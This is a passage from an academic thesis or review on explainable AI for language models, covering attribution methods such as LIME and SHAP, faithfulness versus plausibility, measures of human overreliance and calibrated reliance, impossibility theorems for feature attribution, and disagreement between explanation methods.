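# Relying on a single explanation method for language systems, and how non-experts read machine explanations

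## Forms of explanation and the meaning of trust, reliance and calibration

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of computer science that tries to show people why a program produced a particular output. It is needed because modern language software doesn't follow rules that someone wrote down and others can look up. A text classifier sorts texts into categories such as "positive" and "negative". A language model writes text by predicting one word after another. Both turn words into numbers and perform a very large number of arithmetic operations on them. The settings for these operations come from training on example texts. An engineer can inspect every number inside the program and still not know why it classified a given review as negative.

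Researchers have therefore built separate methods for producing explanations, which may take the form of coloured words, a similar past case, a paragraph of prose or a percentage. Practitioners, who build, test or deploy such systems, read explanations mainly to find faults. Lay users, who have no training in machine learning, read them, if at all, to decide whether to accept an answer. Either kind of reader may see only one form of explanation and mistake it for a complete account. How much harm that does depends on what the form leaves out and on what "trusting" or "relying on" a system means, terms that researchers have used rather loosely.

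### One sentence, explained several ways

A classifier might correctly label the sentence "The service was not good" as negative. The sentence is short enough that readers can judge it without help, so it is easy to see what each form of explanation adds.

A highlight explanation colours the words that mattered most to the label, here presumably "not" and perhaps "good". The colours come from a feature attribution method, which gives each word a number for its influence. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes several families of these methods. Some delete or mask words and record how the output changes, while others compute how sharply the output responds to tiny changes in the numbers that represent a word. The easiest method to follow by hand is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin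 (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*.

LIME uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs. It makes many copies of the sentence with words removed at random, runs each copy through the classifier and records the probability of "negative". Copies closer to the original get larger weights. LIME then fits a simple model that assigns numbers to words and predicts the probability for each copy by adding up the numbers of the words present. It chooses the numbers that minimize the total of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over all copies, where f(z) is the classifier's probability for copy z, g(z) is the simple model's prediction and π(z) is the copy's weight. It also limits how many words can have a number. These numbers become the highlights.

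An invented example using "not good" shows how a LIME explanation can depend on the size of the neighbourhood. Suppose only those two words affect the classifier. The probability of "negative" is 0.95 with both words present, 0.05 without "not", 0.70 without "good" and 0.40 without either. If all four versions count equally, the best-fitting sum gives "not" +0.60 and "good" −0.05. This makes "good" look irrelevant because a sum with one number per word captures only the word's average effect. Adding "good" actually raises the probability by 0.25 when "not" is present and lowers it by 0.35 when "not" is missing. If the weights instead fall off so steeply that only the original and the two copies with one word missing count, "good" gets +0.25, a fair-sized push towards "negative", even though the classifier and the sentence are unchanged. This second fit is exact close to the original but predicts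 an impossible probability of −0.20 for the version with both words removed. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that LIME aims at local fidelity, meaning agreement with the classifier near one input, and that where a classifier is strongly non-linear even there, there may be no faithful sum.

Highlights can still be very informative. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which came from the message header and had nothing to do with religion. However, highlighting single words doesn't show how they work together. Sun describes highlights for pairs of words or phrases, which would mark "not" and "good" as one unit and so partly show how words combine.

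An example-based explanation pairs the sentence being classified with a past case, such as "The food was not great", labelled negative. The reader learns how people labelled a similar sentence but has to guess which similarity mattered, since both sentences contain "not", express a complaint and are five words long. The method that retrieved the example may also measure similarity in a way that has little to do with the classifier.

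A counterfactual explanation shows the reader a change to the input that would have changed the label. For example, it might show that "The service was good" would be labeled positive. The reader cannot tell from this whether another possible change, such as "The service was not bad", would also produce a positive label.

A free-text explanation might read, "The reviewer was unhappy with the service, so the review is negative." This reason would justify the label, but the system may or may not have used it to choose the label. In some systems, a separate component writes the justification after being trained on explanations that people wrote. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that this training makes the text convincing but guarantees nothing about the classifier. A language model can write both the answer and the justification, but it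 writes the justification in a new round of word prediction, after the answer is already in place. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) coins the word "exoplanations" for these texts and treats passing them off as explanations as a dark pattern, an interface design that misleads its users.

Reasoning text comes before the answer: "The sentence is about service. 'Good' is praise, but 'not' reverses it. So the label is negative." A language model predicts its answer from the question and the text it has written so far, so the steps can affect the answer, whereas a justification written afterwards cannot. But the model might have answered "negative" whatever the steps were, and the text may omit something that influenced the result. Sun notes that researchers introduced reasoning text mainly to get better answers on multi-step problems, and that explaining those answers was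 an additional use.

A confidence figure, such as "negative, 95%", is an estimate of how likely the label is to be right, with no reason given. It is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the labels given a figure of 95% are right. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) observe in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that reliable figures are harder to compute for large language models than for older predictive models.

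For factual questions, a system can also show a source passage. One of Sun's running examples is the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the United States. If a system answers "true" and shows a passage that places the riots in Los Angeles County and gives that county's rank, the reader can check the answer without knowing anything about the system. The aids described above serve a different purpose. *Show Me the Evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) separates aids that get people to weigh the evidence themselves from aids that help them understand the system and its reliability. A source passage can be wrong or incomplete, and it doesn't show whether the system used it.

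### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

Because these forms serve different purposes, "a good explanation" can mean several things. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the output, from plausibility, which is how convincing it seems to a person. Researchers had often confused the two. Usefulness, which Sun calls utility, is whether the explanation helps someone reach a goal, such as catching a wrong answer.

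Any of these can occur without the others. A crude classifier might label every sentence containing "not" as negative. It would label "The service was not good" correctly, and almost anyone would be satisfied by a written explanation that "not" reverses the praise in "good". But that explanation would be false, because the classifier ignores "good". In the newsgroup case, the header words look like nonsense, but they revealed what the classifier was using.

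An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg construct a case in which a program colours random content words whenever a classifier's answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Readers would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking displays and reject the silly ones, and they would make better decisions as a result, even though no display would reflect what mattered to the classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore rule out using people's task performance as evidence of faithfulness. Conversely, a printout of every arithmetic operation in a language model would be perfectly faithful but no help to anyone. A justification that sounds equally convincing for right and wrong answers is plausible, but it does not help a reader tell them apart.

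Researchers can measure plausibility easily by asking people. Faithfulness is much harder to measure, because although researchers can delete the highlighted words and see whether the label changes, they have no record of a model's "true reasons" to compare an explanation with. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that many supposed tests of faithfulness check only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another. Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, criticise work on language models for favouring plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg also think a yes-or-no verdict sets too high a bar, because every explanation simplifies and so one can always find an input where it fails. They think it makes more sense to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and particular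 inputs.

The distinction between plausible and faithful explanations matters in practice. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and who believes the explanation shows how the program reached its prediction. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here.

### Two errors under one name

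That judge could go wrong in two ways, and the word "overreliance" covers both.

Overreliance usually refers to how people use a system's answers. Ibrahim and colleagues define it as accepting a system's output when it is wrong, or handing the system a decision it should not make. For example, a programmer overrelies on a system by pasting in generated code that has a security hole. Underreliance is the opposite error of rejecting sound help.

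The other meaning concerns explanations. A reader can take one explanation for a full account of the model, or read into it things that it does not contain. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) reports both habits and finds that readers misread the easiest explanations more. With the crude classifier, for example, a reader sees "not" highlighted in "The service was not good", agrees with the label and concludes that the program understands negation. The label is right, so the reader has not over-relied on an answer, but the belief about the program is wrong. It will mislead the reader when the program labels "The service was not bad" as negative.

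Overreliance on an explanation can occur even when every answer so far has been correct, and a person can accept a wrong answer without having looked at any explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues drew a related distinction between trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model enough to deploy it. A misread explanation does the most damage to people's judgement of the model, because it leads them to expect the wrong behaviour on inputs they have not seen. An experiment that counts only accepted answers will not detect this damage.

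### Trust, reliance and calibration in numbers

Most researchers define trust in automation as John Lee and Katrina See did in 2004: the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, or what the person does with the agent's advice. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) shows how badly researchers can confuse the two. Of two well-known experiments presented as measuring trust, one counted how often people followed the machine's advice and the other used a questionnaire. Their results cannot confirm or contradict each other because they measured different things.

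People can rely on advice without trusting its source. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a customer who does not trust the bank's adviser but decides that the advice is still the best option available. Someone else may trust an adviser in general but reject one piece of advice. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect it.

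The goal is calibrated reliance, which means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, so more reliance is not always better. Suppose a system gives ten answers, six right and four wrong. Reader A accepts five of the right answers and three of the wrong ones. A has therefore judged six answers correctly, the five right ones accepted and the one wrong one rejected. Reader B accepts four of the right answers and one of the wrong ones, and so judges seven correctly while accepting three fewer answers than A.

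| Measure | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of right answers accepted | 5 of 6 (83%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| Share of wrong answers accepted | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 3 of 8 (38%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| Share of correct judgements | 6 of 10 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |

Reader B scores higher overall but rejects two correct answers, while A rejects only one. If rejecting a correct answer does far more harm than accepting a wrong one, A may be the better reader. But A's score of 60% is the same as someone would get by accepting all ten answers without reading them.

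The second and third rows are easy to confuse. The share of wrong answers accepted is the usual measure of overreliance on an answer. The share of accepted answers that are wrong depends heavily on how accurate the system is. If reader A used a system that is right nine times in ten and still accepted 83% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are wrong would drop from 38% to about 9%, though A would be no more careful. Two experiments whose systems err at different rates therefore can't be compared by the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

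The acceptance rate alone is even less informative. Schoeffer and colleagues give an example of ten binary decisions in which the system is right on seven and the person accepts seven. The final decisions can be anywhere from 40% to 100% correct, depending on which seven the person accepts. They also calculate the expected accuracy of someone who accepts answers at a given rate without knowing which are right. By that formula, reader A, who accepts eight of ten, would score 56% by guessing and actually scores 60%. Reader B, who accepts five, would score 50% by guessing but scores 70%, so B is much better than A at telling right answers from wrong ones.

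Now suppose both readers fill in a trust questionnaire that includes an item Schemmer and colleagues used, "I think I can trust the AI", and both rate it 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. We can't work out any of the numbers in the table from those ratings. Even a rating that perfectly tracked the number of acceptances would give only the totals, eight and five, and every row of the table also depends on which of the accepted answers were right. Because a rating is one number for the whole system, it can't show whether someone's reliance is calibrated across individual answers. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, average trust was almost the same with highlights (4.40) as without (4.45), although people who saw highlights switched to correct advice more often. A survey, *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), found such mismatches between ratings and behaviour in several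 studies, and also found that ratings remain the most common measure.

When reader A accepts a right answer, a behavioural count does not show whether the system changed A's mind or merely agreed with it. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people for a first answer before showing them the advice. Suppose the system gives A six right answers and four wrong ones. On the six right answers, A's first answer was right four times and wrong twice, and A corrected one of those two mistakes after seeing the advice. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that people correct after right advice, here one in two. On the four wrong answers, A had already made the same mistake twice and had been right twice, but switched to the system's wrong answer in one of those last two cases. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that people keep despite wrong advice, also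 one in two. A plain count would show that A accepted three wrong answers, although the system misled A on only one of them.

Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Ten used the plain counts, ten used the measures that need a person's first answer before they see the advice, and two sorted outcomes by whether the machine's influence helped or harmed. Schoeffer and colleagues object to asking for a first answer because in much real work the advice is on the screen from the start, and because a person who has committed to an answer may cling to it.

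Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) raise a deeper objection in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, which is that counting every accepted wrong answer as overreliance judges people by outcomes. If a system is right nine times in ten and nothing on the screen hints at which answer is wrong, a person who is less accurate alone should accept all ten answers, but will then be counted as having over-relied once. The counts can even be misleading about whether people should rely on a system more or less. People working with a system often do better than they would alone but worse than the system would alone, which suggests that they should have followed it more, yet most of the errors counted may be cases where they accepted wrong advice.

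Guo and colleagues propose comparing people with an ideal reasoner who has the same information. They look only at cases where the person and the system disagree, and divide the person's shortfall from the ideal into two parts: the loss from following the system too often or too seldom overall, and the loss from following it on the wrong occasions. Someone who misjudges how good the system is may just need to be told its accuracy, but someone who cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones needs help with the individual case, which an explanation might provide.

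## Formal reasons why no single explanation settles how a model behaves

In the LIME example, "good" got either −0.05 or +0.25 for the same text and classifier, depending on which altered copies counted. A better method may not fix this, because there may be no true number to find. A made-up scorer with only four possible inputs shows why.

The scorer gives 0 to an empty text, 0 to "not", +1 to "good" and −1 to "not good", where higher means more favourable. These four scores describe the program completely. How much does "good" contribute to the −1?

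### Three correct numbers for one word

One way to measure the contribution of "good" is to add it to an empty page and subtract the score without the word from the score with it. The score goes from 0 to +1, so the contribution is +1 − 0 = +1. Another way is to delete "good" from "not good", which scores −1. The remaining "not" scores 0, so the contribution is −1 − 0 = −1.

The Shapley value averages over these two situations. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing a joint profit among the people who earned it, and the attribution method SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) applies it to a model's inputs. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that word is added, taken over every possible order of adding the words. Adding "good" changes the score by +1 if it comes first and by −1 if it comes after "not", so its average is 0. For "not", the changes are 0 and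 −2, which average −1.

For a text of d words, the Shapley value of word i is φ(i) = (1/d) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(d−1, |S|). The sum runs over every set S of the other words, v(S) is the score when only the words in S are present, and C(d−1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) lists the rules that single out this formula. The values must add up to the full score minus the empty score (here 0 − 1 = −1). Words that always make the same difference get the same value, and a word that never makes a difference gets 0. Adding two scorers together also adds their values.

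All three numbers are correct. The +1 is the score of a review that contains only the word "good". The −1 means that deleting "good" would raise the score by a point. The 0 is the word's share of the total under Shapley's rules. The scorer still uses the word, although a reader who sees "good" left uncoloured might well think otherwise.

Covert and colleagues show that all three numbers also come from fitting a sum of word values to the scores, as LIME does, with different weights on the scores. If only the empty text and single words count, "good" gets +1. If only the full text and the versions with one word missing count, it gets −1. Shapley's weights make the sum match the scores of the empty and full text exactly, which gives 0. The table compares each fitted sum's predictions with the actual scores.

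| Text | Actual score | Fit giving "good" +1 | Shapley fit, giving 0 | Fit giving "good" −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| "not" | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| "good" | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| "not good" | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

As in the LIME example, every fit goes wrong somewhere, because a sum allows each word only one effect.

### The impossibility theorems

A program that ignores "good" and gives −1 to any text containing "not" would have the same Shapley values as the original scorer in the table, 0 for "good" and −1 for "not". But deleting "good" from "not good" changes only the original scorer's output. Someone who saw only the Shapley values could not tell which program produced them.

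Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that a large family of methods, those that are both complete and linear, has this problem. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus the model's average output over a chosen set of reference inputs, the baseline. It is linear if the attributions for a sum of models equal the sum of the attributions for each model. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up how sharply the output responds along a path from the baseline to the input. The theorems also require continuous features, such as income, and a class of models rich enough to behave one way near the input and another way elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this last requirement.

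A single feature x between 0 and 1 shows the idea of the proof. Let the input be x = 0.5 and the baseline be all values from 0 to 1, equally weighted. The model f(x) = x outputs 0.5 at the input and 0.5 on average, so completeness forces an attribution of 0. The model f(x) = 1 − x has the same output at the input and the same average, so it also gets 0. But a small increase in x raises the output of f(x) = x and lowers that of f(x) = 1 − x.

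The attribution can also change while the model's behaviour near the input stays the same. If f(x) = x between 0.4 and 0.6 and the output is 0 everywhere else, the average drops to 0.1, so the attribution at x = 0.5 becomes +0.4. If the output elsewhere is 1 instead, the attribution becomes −0.4. By linearity, the argument extends to models with many features, since such models can be built by adding single-feature models together.

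The theorems are best known for the claim that these methods can do no better than random guessing. Suppose an auditor uses the attribution to decide whether the output rises with x. Sensitivity is how often the auditor answers "yes" when the output does rise, and specificity is how often the auditor answers "no" when it does not. An auditor who ignores the attribution and answers "yes" at random 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 70%. The two add up to 100%, as they would at any rate of guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule for reading the attribution can guarantee a higher total across all the models in the class. For example, the models x and 1 − x both get an attribution of 0, so the auditor has to answer "yes" equally often for both.

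This is a worst-case result. It doesn't show that attributions are random, or how often the models that cause the problem occur in practice. If the auditor already knows that the model is a straight line, the attribution reveals its slope at any input that differs from the baseline average. The theorems also don't automatically apply to deleting words, because a word is either present or absent, but the two scorers above show that the same confusion can arise there.

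### Local approximation and the "no free lunch" result

Some popular methods fall outside these theorems. Deleting one word at a time, for example, is not complete, because in the toy case it gives −1 for "good" and −2 for "not", which add up to −3 rather than −1. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) unify more methods in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showing that eight common ones all fit a simple linear model g to the complicated model f around an input x₀. Each method picks the g that minimizes the average of ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ), where ξ is a random change to the input and the loss ℓ is a penalty for disagreement between f and g. The methods differ in the kind of change, which defines the neighbourhood, and in the loss.

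LIME, KernelSHAP (a practical way to estimate Shapley values) and occlusion (which removes one feature at a time) all switch features on or off and penalize the squared difference between outputs. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad instead add small random numbers to the input and compare slopes. Integrated Gradients also compares slopes, but it shrinks the whole input towards zero. Two methods can therefore give different explanations of the same prediction even when both work as designed.

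The "no free lunch" theorem makes this precise. Let d be the smallest worst-case loss that any simple model can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its worst loss is at least d. This is because, by the definition of d, every simple model has a loss of at least d on some input, and so its worst loss is at least d in any neighbourhood that contains that input.

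For the toy scorer, one can work out d by hand. If each prediction is a sum of word values, the predictions for the empty text and "not good" have the same total as those for "not" and "good". For the actual scores, the two totals differ by 2. The four prediction errors must account for this difference, so at least one of them is half a point or more, whatever the weights.

The theorem is less restrictive than its name suggests. The neighbourhood where an explanation fails may contain only inputs that nobody cares about, and if f is a simple model, then d is 0 and one explanation can be right everywhere. Han and colleagues recommend choosing methods that recover the model exactly in that case. They also tested methods on a neural network that predicts life expectancy from data about countries. LIME and the other on-off methods were better at finding unimportant features when the test set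 features to zero, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad were better when the test added random noise, so the choice of test partly determines which method does better. None of the eight methods makes general discrete changes, such as swapping one word for another, which makes them awkward for explaining text.

*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that simple versions of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cannot be among the easy cases. A transformer combines words through attention, which takes a weighted average of the numbers that represent them. For the text "good good good", it averages three identical items and gets the same result as for "good", whereas a sum would grow with each repetition. The proof leaves out word position, but experiments with practical models that use it showed the same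 mismatch.

Leemann and colleagues propose giving each word two scores, one for its effect on its own and one for its weight when other words are present. This fits transformers better, but it would still fail on the toy scorer, because an average of 0 for "not" and +1 for "good" cannot be −1.

### Querying the model directly

A defender of explanations can reply that these results concern only particular questions about particular classes of models, and Bilodeau and colleagues largely agree. They advise stating the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. For example, running the scorer with and without the word "good" shows whether deleting it would raise the score. For a 20-word sentence, testing the deletion of each word in turn takes 21 runs, including one on the full sentence. An exact Shapley calculation needs all 1,048,576 combinations of words, so practical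 methods use samples. Questions about behaviour across a whole region of inputs take more runs, which is a bigger problem with a large language model than with a small classifier.

The reply is a good one, I think most practitioners would say, but "precisely" is doing a lot of work in it.

 

Covert and colleagues found 26 methods that work by removing features, but the methods remove them in different ways. Some replace a feature with zero or a default value, and others average over likely replacements. Deleting a word can also leave a fragment unlike anything in the training data, so the model's response to it may reveal little about how the model handles ordinary sentences.

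Someone also has to think of the question to test, and an attribution can be a useful hint even when it is a poor answer. In the newsgroup case, few people would have asked whether "Posting" affected a classifier's predictions about religion until LIME highlighted the word.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer theorems extend the argument to other forms of explanation. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines when an explanation is informative to someone who already knows the prediction. It compares the set of all models that could have made the prediction with the subset that would also have received the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the subset is less complex, meaning that its members are less able to fit random labels.

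By this standard, gradients and counterfactual explanations are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if it could be a decision tree of any depth. Gradients are uninformative because one can alter any candidate model in a tiny region around the input until its gradient matches the explanation, without changing the model elsewhere. The altered model then fits random labels just as well as the original. The same methods become informative for simpler classes of model, such as shallow trees for SHAP. A developer can also make a gradient informative by guaranteeing that it changes only slowly within a stated distance of the input.

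Günther and colleagues conclude that these explanations provide no tangible information for complex models, but their definition does not support a claim that strong. A counterfactual still shows that one particular change flips the label, which may be exactly what a loan applicant wants to know. Their proofs also concern tabular data, so it is unclear how far they apply to text.

Two other results use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Rao, in *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025), proves that any explanation simpler than the model itself must be wrong somewhere. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, add the model's performance and the difficulty of its task. They define a completely faithful explanation as a text from which a fixed program can compute the probability of every output. Leaving out smaller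 terms, they prove that

average of −log Q(y|x) + average length of the explanation ≥ average of C(y|x).

Q(y|x) is the probability the model gives to the correct output y for input x, so −log Q(y|x) is small when the model is good. C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. A completely faithful explanation supplies the model's probabilities, which can be used, as in file compression, to encode y in about −log Q(y|x) further symbols. The explanation and the encoded y together amount to a program for y, so their combined length is at least C(y|x). If the task is complex and the model is good, the explanation has to be long, and people cannot read very long explanations.

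This bound covers any written explanation, including free text, but it is informative only when outputs are long. A very short program can print "positive" or "negative", so the bound is almost uninformative for a two-label classifier. It also rules out only complete faithfulness. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application, and they leave open how faithful such a partial explanation can be.

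In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) study how retraining a model affects the ranking of its features. If two features are strongly correlated, such as income and the ratio of debt to income, the model from one training run may rely more on the first and the model from the next run more on the second. No ranking can then stay the same across runs and be faithful to both models, unless it calls the two features tied. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, and they suggest averaging attributions over many trained models. The average helps someone who wants to know what the data support, but a person whose application one particular model rejected needs to know about that model. Caraker and colleagues also misdescribe the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although Shapley values have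 both.

### Examples, free text and reasoning text

The theorems about attributions do not show whether other forms of explanation do better or fail. An explanation that presents a similar past case, for example, does not assign a number to each word, so completeness and linearity do not apply to it. Experiments are needed to determine whether it helps a reader.

Free text can describe interactions between words that a sum of per-word contributions cannot. For example, "The score is +1 for 'good' alone, −1 for 'not good' and 0 otherwise" describes the toy scorer briefly and completely faithfully. The theorems do not rule out a sentence that correctly describes an interaction between two words in a large model, but nothing guarantees that a language model's written justification will do so.

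Reasoning text can itself affect the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines reasoning as faithful when the prompt influences the answer through the written steps, and unfaithful when that influence bypasses them. For example, a misleading hint in the prompt might change the answer while the steps stay almost the same and never mention the hint.

*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) distinguishes two standards for a model's written reasoning. The weaker one requires only that the steps and the answer match a correct chain of reasoning, so a model could meet it by settling on the answer first and then writing steps to fit. The stronger one requires the answer to change in the right way when a researcher alters a step. For the review "The service was not good", a researcher could replace the step "'not' reverses the praise" with "'not'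 is a typing error" and check whether the label becomes positive. These standards are definitions and tests rather than impossibility proofs, and a model may pass on one prompt and fail on the next.

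## Computational tests of whether explanation methods agree and reflect the model

Researchers can measure how often two highlight methods mark different words for the same prediction, and which method better reflects the model, without asking anyone to read an explanation.

### Comparing two rankings of words

Suppose a classifier labels the film review "The plot drags but the acting is superb" as positive, and two hypothetical explanation methods score each of its eight words. The table lists the four words with the largest scores, ignoring sign. A plus sign marks a push towards "positive", and a minus sign marks a push away from it.

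| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | superb (+) | superb (+) |
| 2 | drags (−) | but (−) |
| 3 | but (+) | drags (−) |
| 4 | acting (+) | plot (−) |

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, drew on interviews with data scientists to define several measures for comparing such lists. Top-k agreement, which they call feature agreement, is the number of words that appear in both top-k lists, divided by k. Here k is 4 and the lists share "superb", "drags" and "but", so top-k agreement is 75%. Rank agreement counts only the shared words that hold the same position in both lists. Only "superb" does, so rank agreement is 25%. Sign agreement counts the shared words that push the prediction in the same direction under both methods. It is 50% because the methods give "but" opposite signs.

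These figures depend heavily on k. With the same two rankings, top-k agreement is 50% for k = 2 and 100% for k = 3. It is always 100% for k = 8, since both lists contain the whole sentence. Two random rankings of n words share k/n of their top k words on average, so the 75% agreement in the example compares with 50% expected by chance. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) criticises earlier comparisons for ignoring the influence of k. Choosing k for each sentence from the pattern of its scores reduced the disagreement, especially for Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input, which multiplies each slope by the input value.

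### How far methods agree on text

Krishna and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads words one after another, to sort sentences from news articles into four topics. They explained its predictions with LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods. They set k to 11, a quarter of the average sentence length, so random rankings would reach a top-k agreement of about 25%. Plain gradients and Gradient × Input, which have closely related formulas, reached 61% agreement with each other.

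Rank agreement was below 10% for most pairs of methods. Krishna and colleagues read this as disagreement over more than 90% of the top words, which is too harsh, because a word ranked third by one method and fourth by another counts as a complete mismatch. Random rankings of 44 words would score only about 2%. Rank correlation is a fairer summary because it compares the whole order of the words. It is −1 for reversed rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and 1 for identical ones. It was roughly 0.4 to 0.6 between LIME and the other methods and 0.2 to 0.4 between KernelSHAP and the others. The rankings were related, but someone who switched methods would often see different words highlighted.

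Disagreement was worse for text than for tabular data, perhaps because a sentence has more features to rank. The unit being scored also matters. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole regions of the image and had a top-k agreement of 95%, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scored individual pixels and had a rank correlation of 0.001.

A method that agrees well with others on one task may not do so on another. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) compared attention, LIME, DeepLIFT and a gradient-based version of SHAP on a system that summarizes news articles. LIME had the lowest top-k agreement, although on news topics it had agreed with other methods better than KernelSHAP did. DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activity on an input with its activity on a reference input, had the highest, up to 75% for k = 11.

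Example-based explanations have the same problem. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compared 12 methods for tracing a language model's output to examples in its training data. The methods fall into four families, which measure similarity using gradients, the model's internal representations, separate text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) or shared words. Methods within a family largely agreed, but agreement across families was lower and varied with the task. Word-matching methods picked out examples with similarly worded prompts, while methods using internal representations seemed to pick out examples of similar behaviour.

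### Whether disagreement is a fault

Much of this disagreement may not be error. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a plain gradient and KernelSHAP compute different quantities, so agreement would be surprising. Disagreement is informative only if both methods use the same baseline, the same kind of altered input and the same rule for determining the output when words are missing. The paper recommends checking first that both methods explain the same output number and score the same units, such as whole words.

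This objection is mathematically right, as the three correct values for "good" in "not good" showed. But it does not help a reader who sees only coloured words and isn't told which quantity the colours represent. Accurate Shapley values can mislead an editor who wants to know which word to delete to change the label.

The objection also weakens the case for treating agreement as a good sign, because methods with similar formulas can agree and still all miss what the editor wants to know. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods a goal in training the model. An agreement score measures how much the choice of method matters for a given model and text. To find out which highlights are accurate, researchers have to compare them with the model's behaviour.

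### Masking the highlighted words

Researchers usually compare explanation methods by hiding words and running the model again. Comprehensiveness is high if hiding the top-ranked words changes the prediction. Sufficiency is high if the prediction stays the same when only those words remain. Sun used both measures in a framework for comparing highlights, first published in 2025 and now a chapter of the thesis. The framework also scores highlights on agreement with words that people marked, on simulatability (how much the highlights help a second model predict the first model's outputs) and on complexity. Complexity is low when a few highlights have most of the total score, which should make them easier to take in.

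Sun compared highlights for single words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases. The pairs suit tasks whose input has two parts. In one dataset the model decided whether a premise supports a hypothesis, and in the other whether evidence supports a claim. Sun derived each form of highlight from Shapley values, attention and gradients, and tested two fairly small models, BERT and BART. The three methods, two models and two datasets gave 12 comparisons. Because phrases contain more words, Sun hid the same number of words for every form.

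| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Single words best in 7 of 12 comparisons, word pairs in 5 |
| Sufficiency | Phrase pairs best in 7 of 12, single words in 3 |
| Agreement with people | Word pairs and phrase pairs ahead of single words |
| Simulatability | Phrase pairs best in most comparisons |
| Complexity | Phrase pairs and single words about equal, word pairs worse |

Phrase pairs did well on most properties but never scored highest on comprehensiveness. Sun attributes this to words in a phrase that make it readable but don't affect the prediction. If so, these extra words make a highlight look sensible to a person but also make it a less exact record of what the model used.

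Some of the differences are small. With BERT, attention and the premise data, phrase pairs scored 78.3% for overlap with the individual words that people marked, while randomly chosen phrase pairs scored 77.0%. The gap was much larger when the highlights had to match the connections that people drew between the two parts of the input, with phrase pairs scoring 57.4% and random ones 33.8%.

No technique for computing the scores was best on every property either. For example, Shapley values and attention did better than gradients on comprehensiveness, but gradients agreed best with people on the fact-checking data.

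Researchers have since run masking tests on larger language models. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined 60 cases in which a model failed a realistic task, such as writing a Japan itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas. Two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network, identified parts of the input that fixed the failure when altered in all 60 cases. Plain gradients did not do this in every case.

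### Tests in which the right answer is known

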